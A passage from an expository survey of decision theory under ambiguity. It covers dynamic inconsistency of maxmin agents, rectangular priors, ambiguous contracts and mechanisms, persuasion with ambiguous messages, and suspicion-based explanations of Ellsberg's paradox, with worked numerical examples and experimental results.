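Like Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, this one is not consequentialist. The agent knows the ball is not yellow, but its choice still depends on what yellow would have paid. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent would have no payoff to carry forward and would bet on black. Elga's question about Sally also applies here, because an agent that cares only about money needs some reason to care about prizes it can no longer win. One possible reason is that a bookmaker could otherwise charge it for changing its mind.

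### Choosing priors that rule out a reversal

Epstein and Schneider kept prior-by-prior updating and instead restricted the set of priors. Their condition, called rectangularity, concerns combinations of priors. Take the probability of some news from one prior, P, and the probabilities after that news from another prior, Q. The combination gives each state s in E a probability of

R(s) = P(E) · Q(s | E)

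The set is rectangular if it contains every combination of this kind. A maxmin agent with such a set has no reversals when it receives that kind of news.

The set of priors for the 120-ball urn fails this test. Under a prior with no red balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3, and under a prior with no yellow balls, the chance of black given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying these gives black a probability of 1/9, but the agent knows it is 1/3.

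The agent could add all the missing combinations to its set. Its probability for black would then run from 1/9 to 1. At worst, "black or yellow" would still be worth $3.33 and "red or yellow" would be worth nothing, so the agent would never want to swap to "red or yellow". This would protect it from the bookmaker, but it would have to act as if it didn't know that 40 of the balls are black. It would also refuse to pay even $1 for a ticket with a known two-in-three chance of paying $10.

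The agent's original set is already rectangular for some other kinds of news, such as an announcement of whether the ball is black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover what to do after any news, including kinds for which the set is not rectangular. They intend their criticisms to apply to every theory that treats Ellsberg's choices as a rational taste for known odds. Mukerji (2009) argues in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* that many of their main points do not apply to several of the newer models.

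### How often people reverse their plans

*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment which suggests that few people ignore later decisions when they choose. It tested 116 economics students in Bari, half of whom played for real money. In each of 35 problems, a student divided 40 tokens between left and right, and a random move eliminated one of the two amounts. The student then divided the remaining tokens between left and right again, and a second random move determined the payoff. A display of flickering coloured squares gave a rough idea of the odds.

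Caferra and colleagues fitted four models to each student's choices and picked the one that fitted best. They also tested the method on simulated players whose type they knew.

| Type | Paid students | Unpaid students | Simulated players correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: treats each stage as the last | 5.2% | 8.6% | 100% |
| Resolute: sticks to the first plan | 36.2% | 24.1% | 68% |
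| Sophisticated: predicts its later choice | 1.7% | 0% | 60% |
| Expected utility | 56.9% | 67.2% | 50% |

The low figures for myopic students are the most reliable, because the method never confused simulated myopic players with the others. The rest of the classification is much less certain. For example, the method labelled 38 per cent of the simulated expected-utility players as resolute.

The results are also weak evidence of how many people would accept the bookmaker's offers, since nobody offered to let the students pay to reverse a choice. A myopic player in this experiment ignores the second stage, whereas the naive agent with the urn plans for it and then abandons the plan. The fitted models allowed for very little ambiguity, with ranges typically within 5 per cent of each probability, so the students may have had little reason to change their minds.

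### Statistical rules that people abandon after seeing the data

Minimax-regret rules have a related problem. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) ask whether a researcher whose rule specifies in advance what to do for every possible set of data would still want to follow it after seeing the data.

One of their examples, which comes from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, is a trial that assigns each patient to one of two treatments by tossing a coin. The minimax-regret rule compares how far the number of successes for each treatment exceeds half its number of patients. Suppose the results are as follows:

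| | Patients | Successes | Successes beyond half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 1,000 | 550 | 50 |
| New treatment | 100 | 99 | 49 |

The rule picks the old treatment, which worked for 55 per cent of patients, over the new one, which worked for 99 per cent. The estimated difference is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. Lim and Park prove that the rule makes the same choice as a Bayesian who was certain from the start that the success rates differed by a particular amount. Here that amount is about 2.3 points, which few people would still believe after seeing these results.

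Coin tosses would almost never split 1,100 patients this unevenly. But in Lim and Park's simulations of trials with 1,000 patients, the rule sometimes disagreed with an ordinary significance test in less extreme cases too, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent.

In another example, a government has two studies of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. The minimax-regret rule gives no weight to the first study, so it rejects the policy if the first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second estimates −0.05. Yet subtracting 2 for the difference in populations and 1.96 for sampling error from the first study's estimate still leaves a benefit of at least 1.04.

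The rule's guarantee holds only for a researcher who follows the rule whatever the data show, so one who would overrule it in such cases does not get the guarantee. A company that supplies the data should therefore expect the regulator to do whatever it finds convincing after seeing them, unless something binds the regulator to its rule.

Lim and Park's remedy uses a single probability distribution for the data and applies the cautious rule only after the data arrive. In the 120-ball urn, suppose the agent puts the chance of "not yellow" at 2/3. "Black or yellow" is then worth 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 3.33 = $5.56, and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 0 = $3.33. The agent chooses "black or yellow" and has no reason to change its mind later. This remedy is milder than adding every missing combination to the set of priors, but the agent again loses its preference for the ticket with known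 odds. It also has to assign a single probability to whether the ball is yellow, although the urn was ambiguous because the agent was uncertain how many balls were yellow.

### Whether rivals would compete the profit away

If one bookmaker charges $3 for a swap, another can undercut it by charging $2. Suppose several bookmakers believe that the urn has 40 balls of each colour. On average, neither swap costs them anything, so competition should push both fees towards zero. A naive agent would still swap its ticket and then swap it back, but it would lose almost nothing.

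Laibson and Yariv's *Safety in Markets* (2007) proves a general result of this kind. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if they have unusual preferences or wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit some of the same consumers. The theorem covers preferences that are separable over time, so it does not automatically extend to agents with sets of priors. However, the reasoning about the fees does not depend on why the agent wants to swap.

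In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who wrongly predict their own behaviour. The naive agent makes this mistake, but the sophisticated one does not.

Competition does not protect an agent that can deal with only one supplier or trading platform. It also does little to reduce the price an agent pays a bookmaker not to reveal the colour of the ball, because if several bookmakers know the colour, paying one does not stop the others from announcing it.

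## How a counterparty can profit by creating ambiguity

The bookmaker's urn was ambiguous before anyone made an offer, but a counterparty that writes the terms of a deal can create the ambiguity itself. It announces several possible rules and commits to applying one of them without saying which.

This works because a maxmin agent judges each action by the rule under which that action pays least. The worst case can differ between actions, as it did for the bets on Ellsberg's urn, so a designer can choose rules under which the action it wants always pays the same, while each alternative pays badly under at least one rule.

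A Bayesian agent gives each possible rule a probability and treats the set as equivalent to one average rule. The designer could have announced that average rule, and therefore gains nothing by staying silent, provided both sides agree on the probabilities.

### A contract with two possible payment rules

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who cannot observe an agent's effort and so pays for results. The following example is adapted from the paper, with the amounts multiplied by 100 and a story about a lost part added.

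A firm has lost a part worth $200 to it. The part is equally likely to be in the north or south warehouse. The firm hires an agent to look for it, and the agent must book its visits in advance. Searching one warehouse costs the agent $25, and searching both costs $75. If the agent finds the part, the firm learns where it was, but the firm can't observe where the agent looked. It also can't make the agent pay if the search fails.

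Suppose the firm offers $a if the part turns up in the north and $b if it turns up in the south. The agent prefers searching both warehouses to searching only the north if

(a + b)/2 − 75 ≥ a/2 − 25

which simplifies to b ≥ 100. By the same reasoning, a must also be at least 100. The firm therefore has to pay $100 wherever the part turns up. It keeps $100, and the agent gains $25.

Now suppose the firm announces two possible rules. Rule N pays $150 if the part turns up in the north and nothing if it turns up in the south, and rule S does the reverse. The agent's expected gains are:

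| Agent searches | Under rule N | Under rule S | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| north only | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| south only | −$25 | $50 | −$25 |
| both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A maxmin agent will search both warehouses, assuming it does what the firm asks when it is indifferent. The firm now pays $75 on average instead of $100, and keeps $125. The agent loses the $25 it would have gained from an ordinary contract, but does no worse than if it had refused the job.

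A Bayesian agent would not search both warehouses. If it assigns probability q to rule N, searching only the north is worth 75q − 25 and searching only the south is worth 75(1 − q) − 25. One of these is always at least $12.50. To get both warehouses searched, the firm would have to go back to paying $100.

The firm publishes both rules and the agent books its visits before the firm, a court or a random device picks one. If the agent searches both warehouses, each rule costs the firm $75 on average, so the firm has no reason to favour either and the agent can believe that both are possible. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025), which studies contracts with a fixed number of payment rules, calls the principal's threat implausible unless the rules have the same expected cost. The firm must also be unable to pick the rule after learning where the part is. Otherwise it would choose the one that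 pays nothing, and an agent that expected this would not search.

The gain can be much larger than in this example. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent has n possible actions, including doing nothing, and no outcome costs the principal money, ambiguity can multiply the principal's profit by up to n − 1, so the principal gains nothing when there are only two actions. If some outcomes cost the principal money, the multiple has no limit. An ambiguous contract can also induce actions that no ordinary contract could, such as one that costs the agent more than a mixture of other actions with the same results.

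Sometimes the agent gains too. In another example from the same paper, the best ordinary contract gives the principal 3 and the agent 0, while an ambiguous one gives the principal 4 and the agent 0.2. With ambiguity, the principal can afford to get the agent to work harder, and the agent keeps a little of the extra output.

An agent can protect itself by insisting on a contract in which, of any two possible payment rules, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Dütting and colleagues show that the principal then gains nothing from ambiguity. Suppose a salesperson doesn't know whether their commission is 8 or 10 per cent. The worst case is 8 per cent whatever they do, so the firm could just as well have announced that rate. The protection disappears if the contract also includes a fixed fee of unknown size, because one rule could then have the higher fee and another the higher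 commission.

### A seller who hides which offers it will refuse

*The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) shows that a seller can use the same method on a buyer without knowing how much the buyer values the item. The seller commits to a way of selling but hides some of its features.

For example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be any multiple of $10 from $10 to $100, and the item costs the seller nothing. With a Bayesian buyer, the seller does best by setting a price of $50 or $60, either of which earns $30 on average. The buyer gains $15 on average at $50 and $10 at $60.

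Instead, the seller asks the buyer to state its value and sells the item at that price, unless the stated value is on a secret refusal list. In that case there is no sale and no payment. The buyer knows that the seller is using one of five lists:

- $90
- $80 and $10
- $70 and $20
- $60 and $30
- $50 and $40

An honest buyer gains nothing under any list. A buyer with a value of $100 could gain $50 by claiming a value of $50 under four of the lists, but nothing under the last. Every value below $100 is on some list, so no lie has a better worst case than honesty. If the maxmin buyer is honest when indifferent, the seller earns $46 on average, whichever list it uses.

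A Bayesian buyer that thought the five lists equally likely would claim $10 however much it valued the item, since that gives it a four-in-five chance of getting the item for $10. The seller would then earn only $8 on average, so it would use a plain price instead.

Dütting and colleagues also report that, with n possible values, the best scheme needs at most n − 1 sets of selling rules, and that as n grows, the seller can come arbitrarily close to taking the whole surplus. In the example, if values came in steps of $1, the seller could use lists that each add up to $99, and refusals would cost it an average of only 99 cents out of an average value of $50.50.

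Hidden rules can also leave money with the bidders. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, considers an organiser who must not keep the proceeds of an auction. Three bidders bid 9, 6 and 1, and the winner would normally pay the second-highest bid, 6. If the organiser always shared this money among the losers, they would have a reason to bid higher. Instead, the organiser announces two rules and picks one after the bidding, without regard to the bids. Under one rule the winner pays 6 and the others receive 3 each, and under the other nobody pays anything. Each bidder's worst case is the same as in the ordinary auction, so maxmin bidders have no reason to change their bids, and no bidder pays more than before.

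### Messages with two possible meanings

In the contract and the sale, the agent makes one decision while every rule is still possible. A designer can also send the agent an ambiguous message before the decision. *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) illustrates this with an urn.

The urn holds 60 balls of one kind and 30 of another; call them red and black. Each ball also has a stamp, either a circle or a square. Either all the red balls have circles and all the black ones have squares, or it is the other way round. The agent sees the stamp on the ball that comes out, but not its colour, and then chooses a bet:

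| | If red | If black | Average before seeing the stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $2 | $1 | $1.67 |
| Bet B | $3 | $0 | $2.00 |

Before seeing the stamp, the agent knows that the chance of red is 2/3 and plans to take bet B. Suppose it then sees a circle. Under one of its priors the ball is certainly red, and under the other it is certainly black. Bet A pays at least $1, while bet B might pay nothing, so an agent that updates prior by prior takes bet A. It does the same if it sees a square. Seeing the stamp therefore costs it 33 cents on average.

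No designer could make a Bayesian agent choose bet A after each of the two stamps. The agent prefers bet B whenever it thinks red is more likely than black. Its probabilities of red after the two stamps must average to 2/3, so at least one of them is above 1/2, and the agent takes bet B after that stamp.

In Bose and Renou's game, the colour corresponds to another player's private information, bet A to telling the designer the truth, and bet B to lying. Both players first report to a communication device, which sends each an ambiguous message about the other's report. They then report again, and only the second reports affect the outcome. The designer gets honest reports that Bayesian players would not give. Bose and Renou also show that a seller can use ambiguous messages to take a buyer's entire surplus, even if nothing was ambiguous to begin with. The published version, *Mechanism Design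 With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (2014), characterises all the outcomes a designer can achieve this way.

The players are not necessarily worse off. Each would gain by lying if the other were honest, but if both lie, they get nothing. In one equilibrium with the same payoffs and no ambiguous messages, each player with a reason to lie does so a quarter of the time and gets $1.50 on average, compared with $1.67 if both are honest.

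A sender with something to sell can use such messages to harm the buyer. Suppose an agent's machine has a 30 per cent chance of a breakdown that would cost $100, and a supplier offers full cover for $60. A Bayesian agent buys only if it thinks a breakdown is at least 60 per cent likely. With an honest, openly described test, the supplier can sell cover at most half the time (0.3 / 0.6), by the same calculation as for the prosecutor and the judge.

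Now suppose the supplier's test prints either X or Y. One letter means the machine will break down and the other means it won't, but the supplier doesn't say which is which. After either letter, a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior can't rule out that a breakdown is certain. At worst it would lose $100 without cover and $60 with it, so it always buys. It pays $60 for cover that is worth $30 on average and that it would have refused without the test.

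According to *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024), Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019) were the first to study senders who use ambiguous messages strategically. In the 2019 model, the receiver decides after reading the message, as the machine's owner does. The receiver can end up worse off than with no communication, and so would rather not receive the message.

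Cheng and colleagues find that, in a broad class of such problems, ambiguous messages help a sender who wants the receiver to take a safe option, meaning one that pays the same in every state, such as full insurance cover, as long as the receiver is ambiguity-averse enough. They don't help if refusing is the safe option. A sender can therefore easily frighten a maxmin agent that decides after reading the message into buying insurance, but the same tactic would not get it to buy a speculative share.

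### Choosing a plan before the message arrives

The owner of the machine does much better if it decides in advance how to respond to each letter, and then sticks to its decision. The expected costs of its plans are:

| Plan | If X means breakdown | If Y means breakdown | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Buy only after X | $18 | $72 | $72 |
| Buy only after Y | $72 | $18 | $72 |
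| Always buy | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The buyer chooses never to buy, so the ambiguous test gains the supplier nothing. Cheng proves that such tests never help a maxmin sender against a maxmin receiver who plans ahead, which covers this case. This is because, as *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* explains, a receiver willing to follow the sender's advice under a set of possible tests (including mixtures of them) would also follow it under at least one test in the set. A maxmin sender values the set at its worst test, so it could do at least as well by openly using a single test under which the receiver would follow its advice. The argument can fail if the receiver also has several priors about the state, because its worst case may then combine different tests with different priors. It therefore remains open whether the sender can gain against such a receiver in problems with more than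 two states or actions.

The sender can gain, however, if it is less ambiguity-averse than a maxmin agent. Cheng and colleagues show this by applying the smooth model to uncertainty about which test the sender is using. In their example, the health of banks is equally likely to be good or bad. A regulator decides how to test it, and an investor then chooses among three investments. The first number in each cell is the regulator's payoff and the second is the investor's.

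| | Defensive | Growth | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in bad health | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Banks in good health | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator wants to stop the investor from speculating, which she does if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the banks are in bad health. A fully accurate test would therefore lead her to speculate whenever the banks are in bad health. The regulator's best ordinary test always reports bad health when the banks are in bad health, and also does so a quarter of the time when they are in good health. A report of bad health then makes the investor exactly 80 per cent sure, so she chooses the defensive investment. The regulator and the investor each get 1.25 on average.

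Suppose instead that the regulator lets a third party run one of two tests, a fully accurate one or a useless one that always reports bad health. Both sides think there is a 78 per cent chance that it is the accurate one. After a report of bad health, a Bayesian investor would be 82 per cent sure that the report was true and would speculate. An ambiguity-averse investor gives more weight to the useless test because she does worse under it. With a particular degree of ambiguity aversion, she acts as if the chance of the accurate test were 75 per cent and chooses the defensive investment. The banks get the accurate test more often than the regulator could otherwise allow, and both sides now average 1.28.

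This investor chooses a full plan before any report arrives and carries it out. Cheng and colleagues prove that ambiguous messages never leave such a receiver worse off than no communication, and that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if the receiver has only two actions. More informative tests help the receiver only if she uses the information, and with two actions the only way to use it well is to respond optimally. The regulator gains because the investor has a third option, which lets her make good use of the test without doing what would be best for her alone. A prosecutor therefore gains nothing from ambiguous evidence when the judge commits to a plan and can only convict or acquit.

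The regulator also must not know in advance which test the third party will run. If it knew, it would agree to the arrangement only when that test gave it at least 1.25. But the investor's plan is a best response to some average of the possible tests, and no such average can give the regulator more than 1.25. So if the regulator knew the test, it could get no more than 1.25 from any of them.

Against a receiver who uses the maxmin rule and plans ahead, a sender who averages its payoff over the tests can come close to its best payoff while the receiver sees no gain by her own valuation. In the banking example, the regulator could make the accurate test 99 per cent likely and get an average payoff of 1.49. A maxmin investor would still value the arrangement at 0.5, its worth under the useless test, which is what she would get with no test. Yet her average payoff would also be 1.49, so the sender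 can gain a lot without making the receiver worse off.

### Tossing a coin

The agent looking for the lost part has another defence, which is to toss a coin to decide which warehouse to search. Under either rule, it then has a one-in-four chance of finding the part in the warehouse that pays. Its expected gain is

1/4 × 150 − 25 = $12.50

whichever rule the firm picks. This beats the $0 it would get by searching both, so the firm has to go back to paying $100. Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds for every ambiguous contract. If the agent can randomise over its actions, there is always an ordinary contract that gives both sides the same payoffs.

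The idea goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who objected in 1961 that people facing Ellsberg's urn could remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion implies that the agent should like this hedge.

Tossing a coin also helps a buyer facing the seller's refusal lists. A buyer with a value of $100 can toss a coin to decide whether to claim $50 or $60. No list contains both amounts, so the buyer gains at least $20 on average under every list, but would gain nothing by reporting the true value. Bose and Renou point out that di Tillio and colleagues consider only buyers who don't randomise.

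But the coin toss only helps if the agent follows it. Suppose the coin lands on north. If the agent then reconsiders, it sees that searching only the north could lose $25 on average, while searching both loses nothing, so it ignores the coin. A computer program might follow the toss more easily than a person, if it could submit the booking automatically before reconsidering. Dütting and colleagues note that theorists still disagree about whether a mental coin toss removes ambiguity.

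Randomising doesn't help an agent that has seen the stamp or the letter. If the agent with the stamped ball takes bet A with probability x and bet B otherwise, its worst-case expected payoff is x dollars, which is highest when it takes bet A for certain. The machine's owner likewise does best in the worst case by buying cover for certain. These agents needed to stick to a plan they had made before the message. Bose and Renou state that their designer's gain depends on some form of dynamic inconsistency.

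### When the maxmin agent does worse

The table compares how each type of agent does when the counterparty uses the best of the offers described above. It assumes that the maxmin agent does not randomise and that it decides after seeing the test result.

| Deal | What the counterparty gets | Bayesian agent's average result | Maxmin agent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost part | $100 from a Bayesian, $125 from a maxmin agent | $25 | $0 |
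| Item worth $10 to $100 | $30 from a Bayesian, $46 from a maxmin agent | $10 or $15 | $0 |
| Cover for the machine | a sale half the time to a Bayesian, always to a maxmin agent | −$30 | −$60 |

In the first two deals, the maxmin agent loses only its share of the gains from trade. The third deal, in which a message changes its mind, is the only one that leaves it worse off than walking away.

These results require a counterparty that can commit to a set of rules and keep its choice among them secret. The agent must treat every rule in the set as possible and have no reliable information about how often each one applies. Odahara notes that repetition could supply this information. If a firm hired many agents to look for lost parts and the agents compared their pay, they might learn that each rule applied half the time, and would then act like Bayesian agents. The agent must also be unable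 to protect itself by tossing a coin when the terms are ambiguous, or by following a plan when the messages are ambiguous.

The comparison also assumes that the Bayesian agent has accurate beliefs about the hidden rule. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that rule N applies and searches only the north warehouse, but the firm has picked rule S. The agent loses $25, while a maxmin agent that searches both warehouses breaks even under either rule. But the firm makes only $100 on average from this Bayesian agent, $25 less than from the maxmin agent, because the firm recovers its part only half the time. The Bayesian agent is therefore more exploitable than the maxmin agent when measured by the agent's loss, but less exploitable when measured by the firm's profit.

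## The case for a Bayesian agent that suspects its counterparty

A Bayesian agent may like an offer until it considers why someone is making it. If the other side probably knows more or has arranged the odds, the agent should revise its probabilities, and it may then refuse without using multiple priors or a worst-case rule. People who hold this view think caution towards unknown odds is right when someone could have rigged or studied them, and a mistake otherwise.

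### Suspicion at Ellsberg's urn

Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, argues that Ellsberg's choices are no paradox if the agent gives some positive probability to strategic behaviour by the person making the offers. To see how this can work, suppose the organiser fills the 90-ball urn after deciding which pair of bets to offer, and the agent thinks there is a probability r that the organiser is hostile. A hostile organiser who is about to offer a choice between red and black puts in no black balls. One who is about to offer "red or yellow" against "black or yellow" puts in no yellow balls. Any other organiser puts in 30 of each colour. The agent's chances of winning are then:

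- (1 − r)/3 on black, compared with 1/3 on red
- (2 − r)/3 on "red or yellow", compared with 2/3 on "black or yellow"

For any r above zero, the agent strictly prefers red in one pair and "black or yellow" in the other, as most people do. The proof that no single probability fits both choices assumes that the urn's contents don't depend on which bets are offered, and this agent isn't sure of that.

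Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue more broadly that people may avoid unknown odds in the laboratory out of habit. They cite Roger Myerson's remark, in a 1991 book, that people usually offer bets only when they have some special information, so a subject in an experiment may react to an innocent offer as if it were a typical one. The habit works well for betting on a horse or buying a used car, where the other people involved can nearly always study or change the odds, but it doesn't help in the laboratory.

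Defenders of ambiguity aversion often say that an agent should be careful because it doesn't know the true probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply with Émile Borel's definition of an event's true probability as the one on which the best-informed people agree. By this definition, an agent that doesn't know the true probability lacks information that someone else could have, and it should worry if that person is on the other side of the bet. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, uses the same definition and quotes a textbook example in which someone tells a room full of meteorologists that the chance of rain tomorrow is 95 per cent. If they all rush to bet with the speaker, the speaker would be wise to reconsider that estimate.

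### What a seller's willingness to sell reveals

Suppose a used car is worth between $2,000 and $10,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value. On average the car is worth $6,000 to the owner and $9,000 to the buyer, so an asking price of $8,000 looks like a bargain.

But only owners who value their car at less than $8,000 will sell at that price. Their cars are worth $5,000 to them on average and $7,500 to the buyer, who would therefore lose $500. More generally, if the owner accepts an offer of t dollars, the car's average value to the buyer is

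1.5 × (2,000 + t)/2

This is less than t whenever t is above $6,000, so the most the buyer should pay is $6,000 instead of $9,000.

The table compares three buyers who each make a single offer. The naive Bayesian knows how likely each offer is to succeed, but doesn't consider which cars it would get. The maxmin buyer treats every value in the range as possible, so it won't pay more than $3,000, what the worst car is worth to it. The table assumes it offers $3,000.

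| Buyer | Offer | Chance of acceptance | Average gain per purchase | Average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | $5,500 | 44% | $125 | $55 |
| Suspicious Bayesian | $4,000 | 25% | $500 | $125 |
| Maxmin | $3,000 | 13% | $750 | $94 |

The suspicious Bayesian does best because it has the right model of the seller. The maxmin agent doesn't need that model and does second best, ahead of the Bayesian that ignores the seller's motives.

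The car example is a variant of a game by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, which Zeckhauser (2010) describes in *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*. In the game, an item is worth between 0 and 100 to the seller and 50% more to the buyer. Students typically bid 50 or 60, but every positive bid loses money on average. If the seller accepts 60, for example, the item is worth an average of 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of 15.

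Zeckhauser warns against always refusing to deal with a better-informed seller. If the item is worth between 1 and 2 to the seller, the buyer does best by offering 2. The seller then always accepts, and the item is worth 2.25 to the buyer on average. The seller still knows more, but the possible gain from trade is now large compared with what the seller could be hiding.

A seller may also know no more than the buyer. Zeckhauser gives a formula for the average value of a purchase in that case:

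a · m · [p · s + (1 − p)]

Here m is the item's average value to sellers, a is how many times more it is worth to the buyer, and p is the chance that the seller is informed. The factor s is the average value of the items that informed sellers part with, as a fraction of m. For the car at $8,000, a is 1.5, m is $6,000 and s is 5/6, so the purchase is worth $9,000 − $1,500p. The buyer should accept if there is less than a two-thirds chance that a seller making this offer knows the car's condition. When the odds are hard for anyone to estimate, Zeckhauser advises comparing one's own knowledge with the other side's, which may be easier.

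### Reading silence

Sellers also choose what to tell the buyer. Suppose cars are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 or $10,000 to buyers, in equal numbers. Every seller has an inspection report, which they can show or hide but can't forge. Competition makes buyers pay what they think a car is worth.

If every seller hid their car's report, buyers would pay $6,000. The owners of the $8,000 and $10,000 cars would do better by showing theirs. The cars without a report would then be worth $4,000 on average, so the owners of $6,000 cars would show their reports. That would lower the average to $3,000, and the owners of $4,000 cars would follow. In the end, only the $2,000 cars would come without a report, and buyers who understand this would pay $2,000 for them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

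The conclusion changes if some sellers have no inspection report to show. Suppose half of all sellers never had an inspection. Owners with bad reports can now pass as owners with none, and the cars without a visible report are worth $5,143 on average. A buyer that assumes the worst about a missing report would offer $2,000 and be outbid on most of these cars. A buyer that infers nothing from a missing report would pay $6,000, overpaying by an average of $857 per car.

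Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a single party with a stake in the outcome may be enough to bring out the facts if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables matter and what the interested parties want. Otherwise, even competition between several parties is not generally sufficient. Zeckhauser makes a similar point about investors, who often don't know which questions to ask. Sellers then announce the good news and leave out the bad, because buyers who don't know a report exists can't be suspicious when it is missing.

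### When suspicion stops trade

If both sides are suspicious, they may never bet at all. Suppose two traders start with the same probabilities, receive private information, and consider a bet in which one's gain is the other's loss. Averaged over all the situations in which both would accept, their gains add up to zero, so they can't both expect to profit. A trader who works this out will see the other's acceptance as a reason to refuse.

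*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a more general theorem about risk-averse traders who start from an allocation that leaves no further gains from trade, given their initial beliefs. If they have rational expectations, meaning they correctly understand how information affects everyone's behaviour, then receiving private information can never lead them to agree on a trade. People can still trade for other reasons, as the hedger does when buying takeover tickets as insurance.

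Real traders seem less suspicious of their counterparties than this agent is. Zeckhauser cites currency trading of $1.9 trillion a day, slightly more than a year's worth of US imports, and says that hedging accounts for only a small part of it. On most of these trades, professionals on both sides apparently expect to make money.

Morris considers two people who start out disagreeing about an event, such as a Republican victory in an election. One thinks the chance is 75 per cent and the other thinks it is 25 per cent. Each then privately sees a signal between 0 and 1, where high numbers point to a victory and 1/2 is neutral. An optimist who ignored the pessimist's reasons for betting would bet on a victory at even odds after seeing any signal above 1/4. Taking those reasons into account raises the threshold to 1/2. If the two had started at 60 and 40 per cent, they would not have bet at any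 odds, whatever signals they saw.

Each person in Morris's model therefore has a range of prices at which they neither buy nor sell, much like a maxmin agent. But this depends on the signals varying smoothly. In an example with only two signals, good and bad, a trader who has seen a bad one will buy a $100 ticket at prices between about $67 and $71, refuse it between about $56 and $67, and buy it again below $56. When the price falls below $67, people who have seen a good signal stop selling, so anyone still selling must have seen a bad one. If a maxmin agent with a fixed set of priors is willing to buy a ticket at one price, it will also buy it at any lower price.

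### Whether ambiguity aversion is misplaced suspicion

Suspicion doesn't easily explain some versions of Ellsberg's experiment. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the agent may bet on either colour in either urn. Morris points out that the agent can infer nothing from this offer, because the organiser can't know which colour the agent will choose. Many people still avoid the unknown urn. Morris suggests that they are misapplying a rule of thumb, which is to distrust anyone who asks for odds at which they would bet either way.

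This makes the theory hard to test, because almost any cautious choice could come from suspicion or a habit of suspicion. Morris proposes looking at several decisions together. If suspicion can explain an agent's choices only by assuming that the same people have different hidden information each time, the agent is probably ambiguity-averse.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, compared unknown odds with known ones that take two steps to work out. There were four urns with ten balls each:

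- One held five red and five black balls.
- One held red and black balls in unknown proportions.
- In one, a random draw made every number of red balls from 0 to 10 equally likely.
- One was equally likely to be all red or all black.

The 142 subjects chose which colour to bet on in each urn, which removed the fear that someone had rigged it against them. They then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Multiplying the probabilities correctly gives a one-in-two chance of winning for each of the three urns with known odds. Of the 23 subjects who priced these three equally, 22 also priced the unknown urn the same as the five-and-five urn. Of the other 119, 113 priced the unknown urn and the five-and-five urn differently.

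Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this to support their view that people who can calculate also know when a rule of thumb doesn't apply. They describe nearly all of the other group as ambiguity-averse, although Halevy's figure also includes people who preferred the unknown urn. The link with suspicion is also weak. Nobody could have rigged the two-step urns, so if people dislike them for the same reason they dislike the unknown urn, that reason may be that they find complicated odds confusing or unpleasant.

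Later experiments found a looser connection between attitudes to ambiguity and the handling of two-step odds. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015), almost a quarter of the subjects who handled two-step odds correctly still treated unknown odds differently. All of them were students at an elite engineering school, so the arithmetic is unlikely to have confused them. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most of its subjects, who were students and policy makers, combined known probabilities correctly when these were simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to how people handled two-step uncertainty when one step was subjective.

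A more direct test removes the better-informed party. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, had participants fill one another's urns. Each chose one of two symbols to send to the others, with no effect on their own payment, and could then bet on a coin toss or on a symbol. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 people in total, more people bet on a symbol than on the coin. The participants had no financial reason to choose carefully, but the ambiguous bets were again more popular in a further experiment that paid people according to their choices.

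However, people tended to bet on the symbol they had sent to others. They may have assumed that others would choose as they did, which would make the symbol a better bet than the coin. Chen accepts that this could have hidden slight ambiguity aversion.

Chen also discusses a 2015 experiment by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets, who filled an urn by dropping balls through a board of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Nobody could have rigged the urn, yet most subjects avoided the unknown odds, about as often as they did with an ordinary urn. Chen objects that the instructions told subjects the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which might have discouraged them from choosing that urn. Together, these results suggest that suspicion explains some ambiguity aversion, but probably not all of it.

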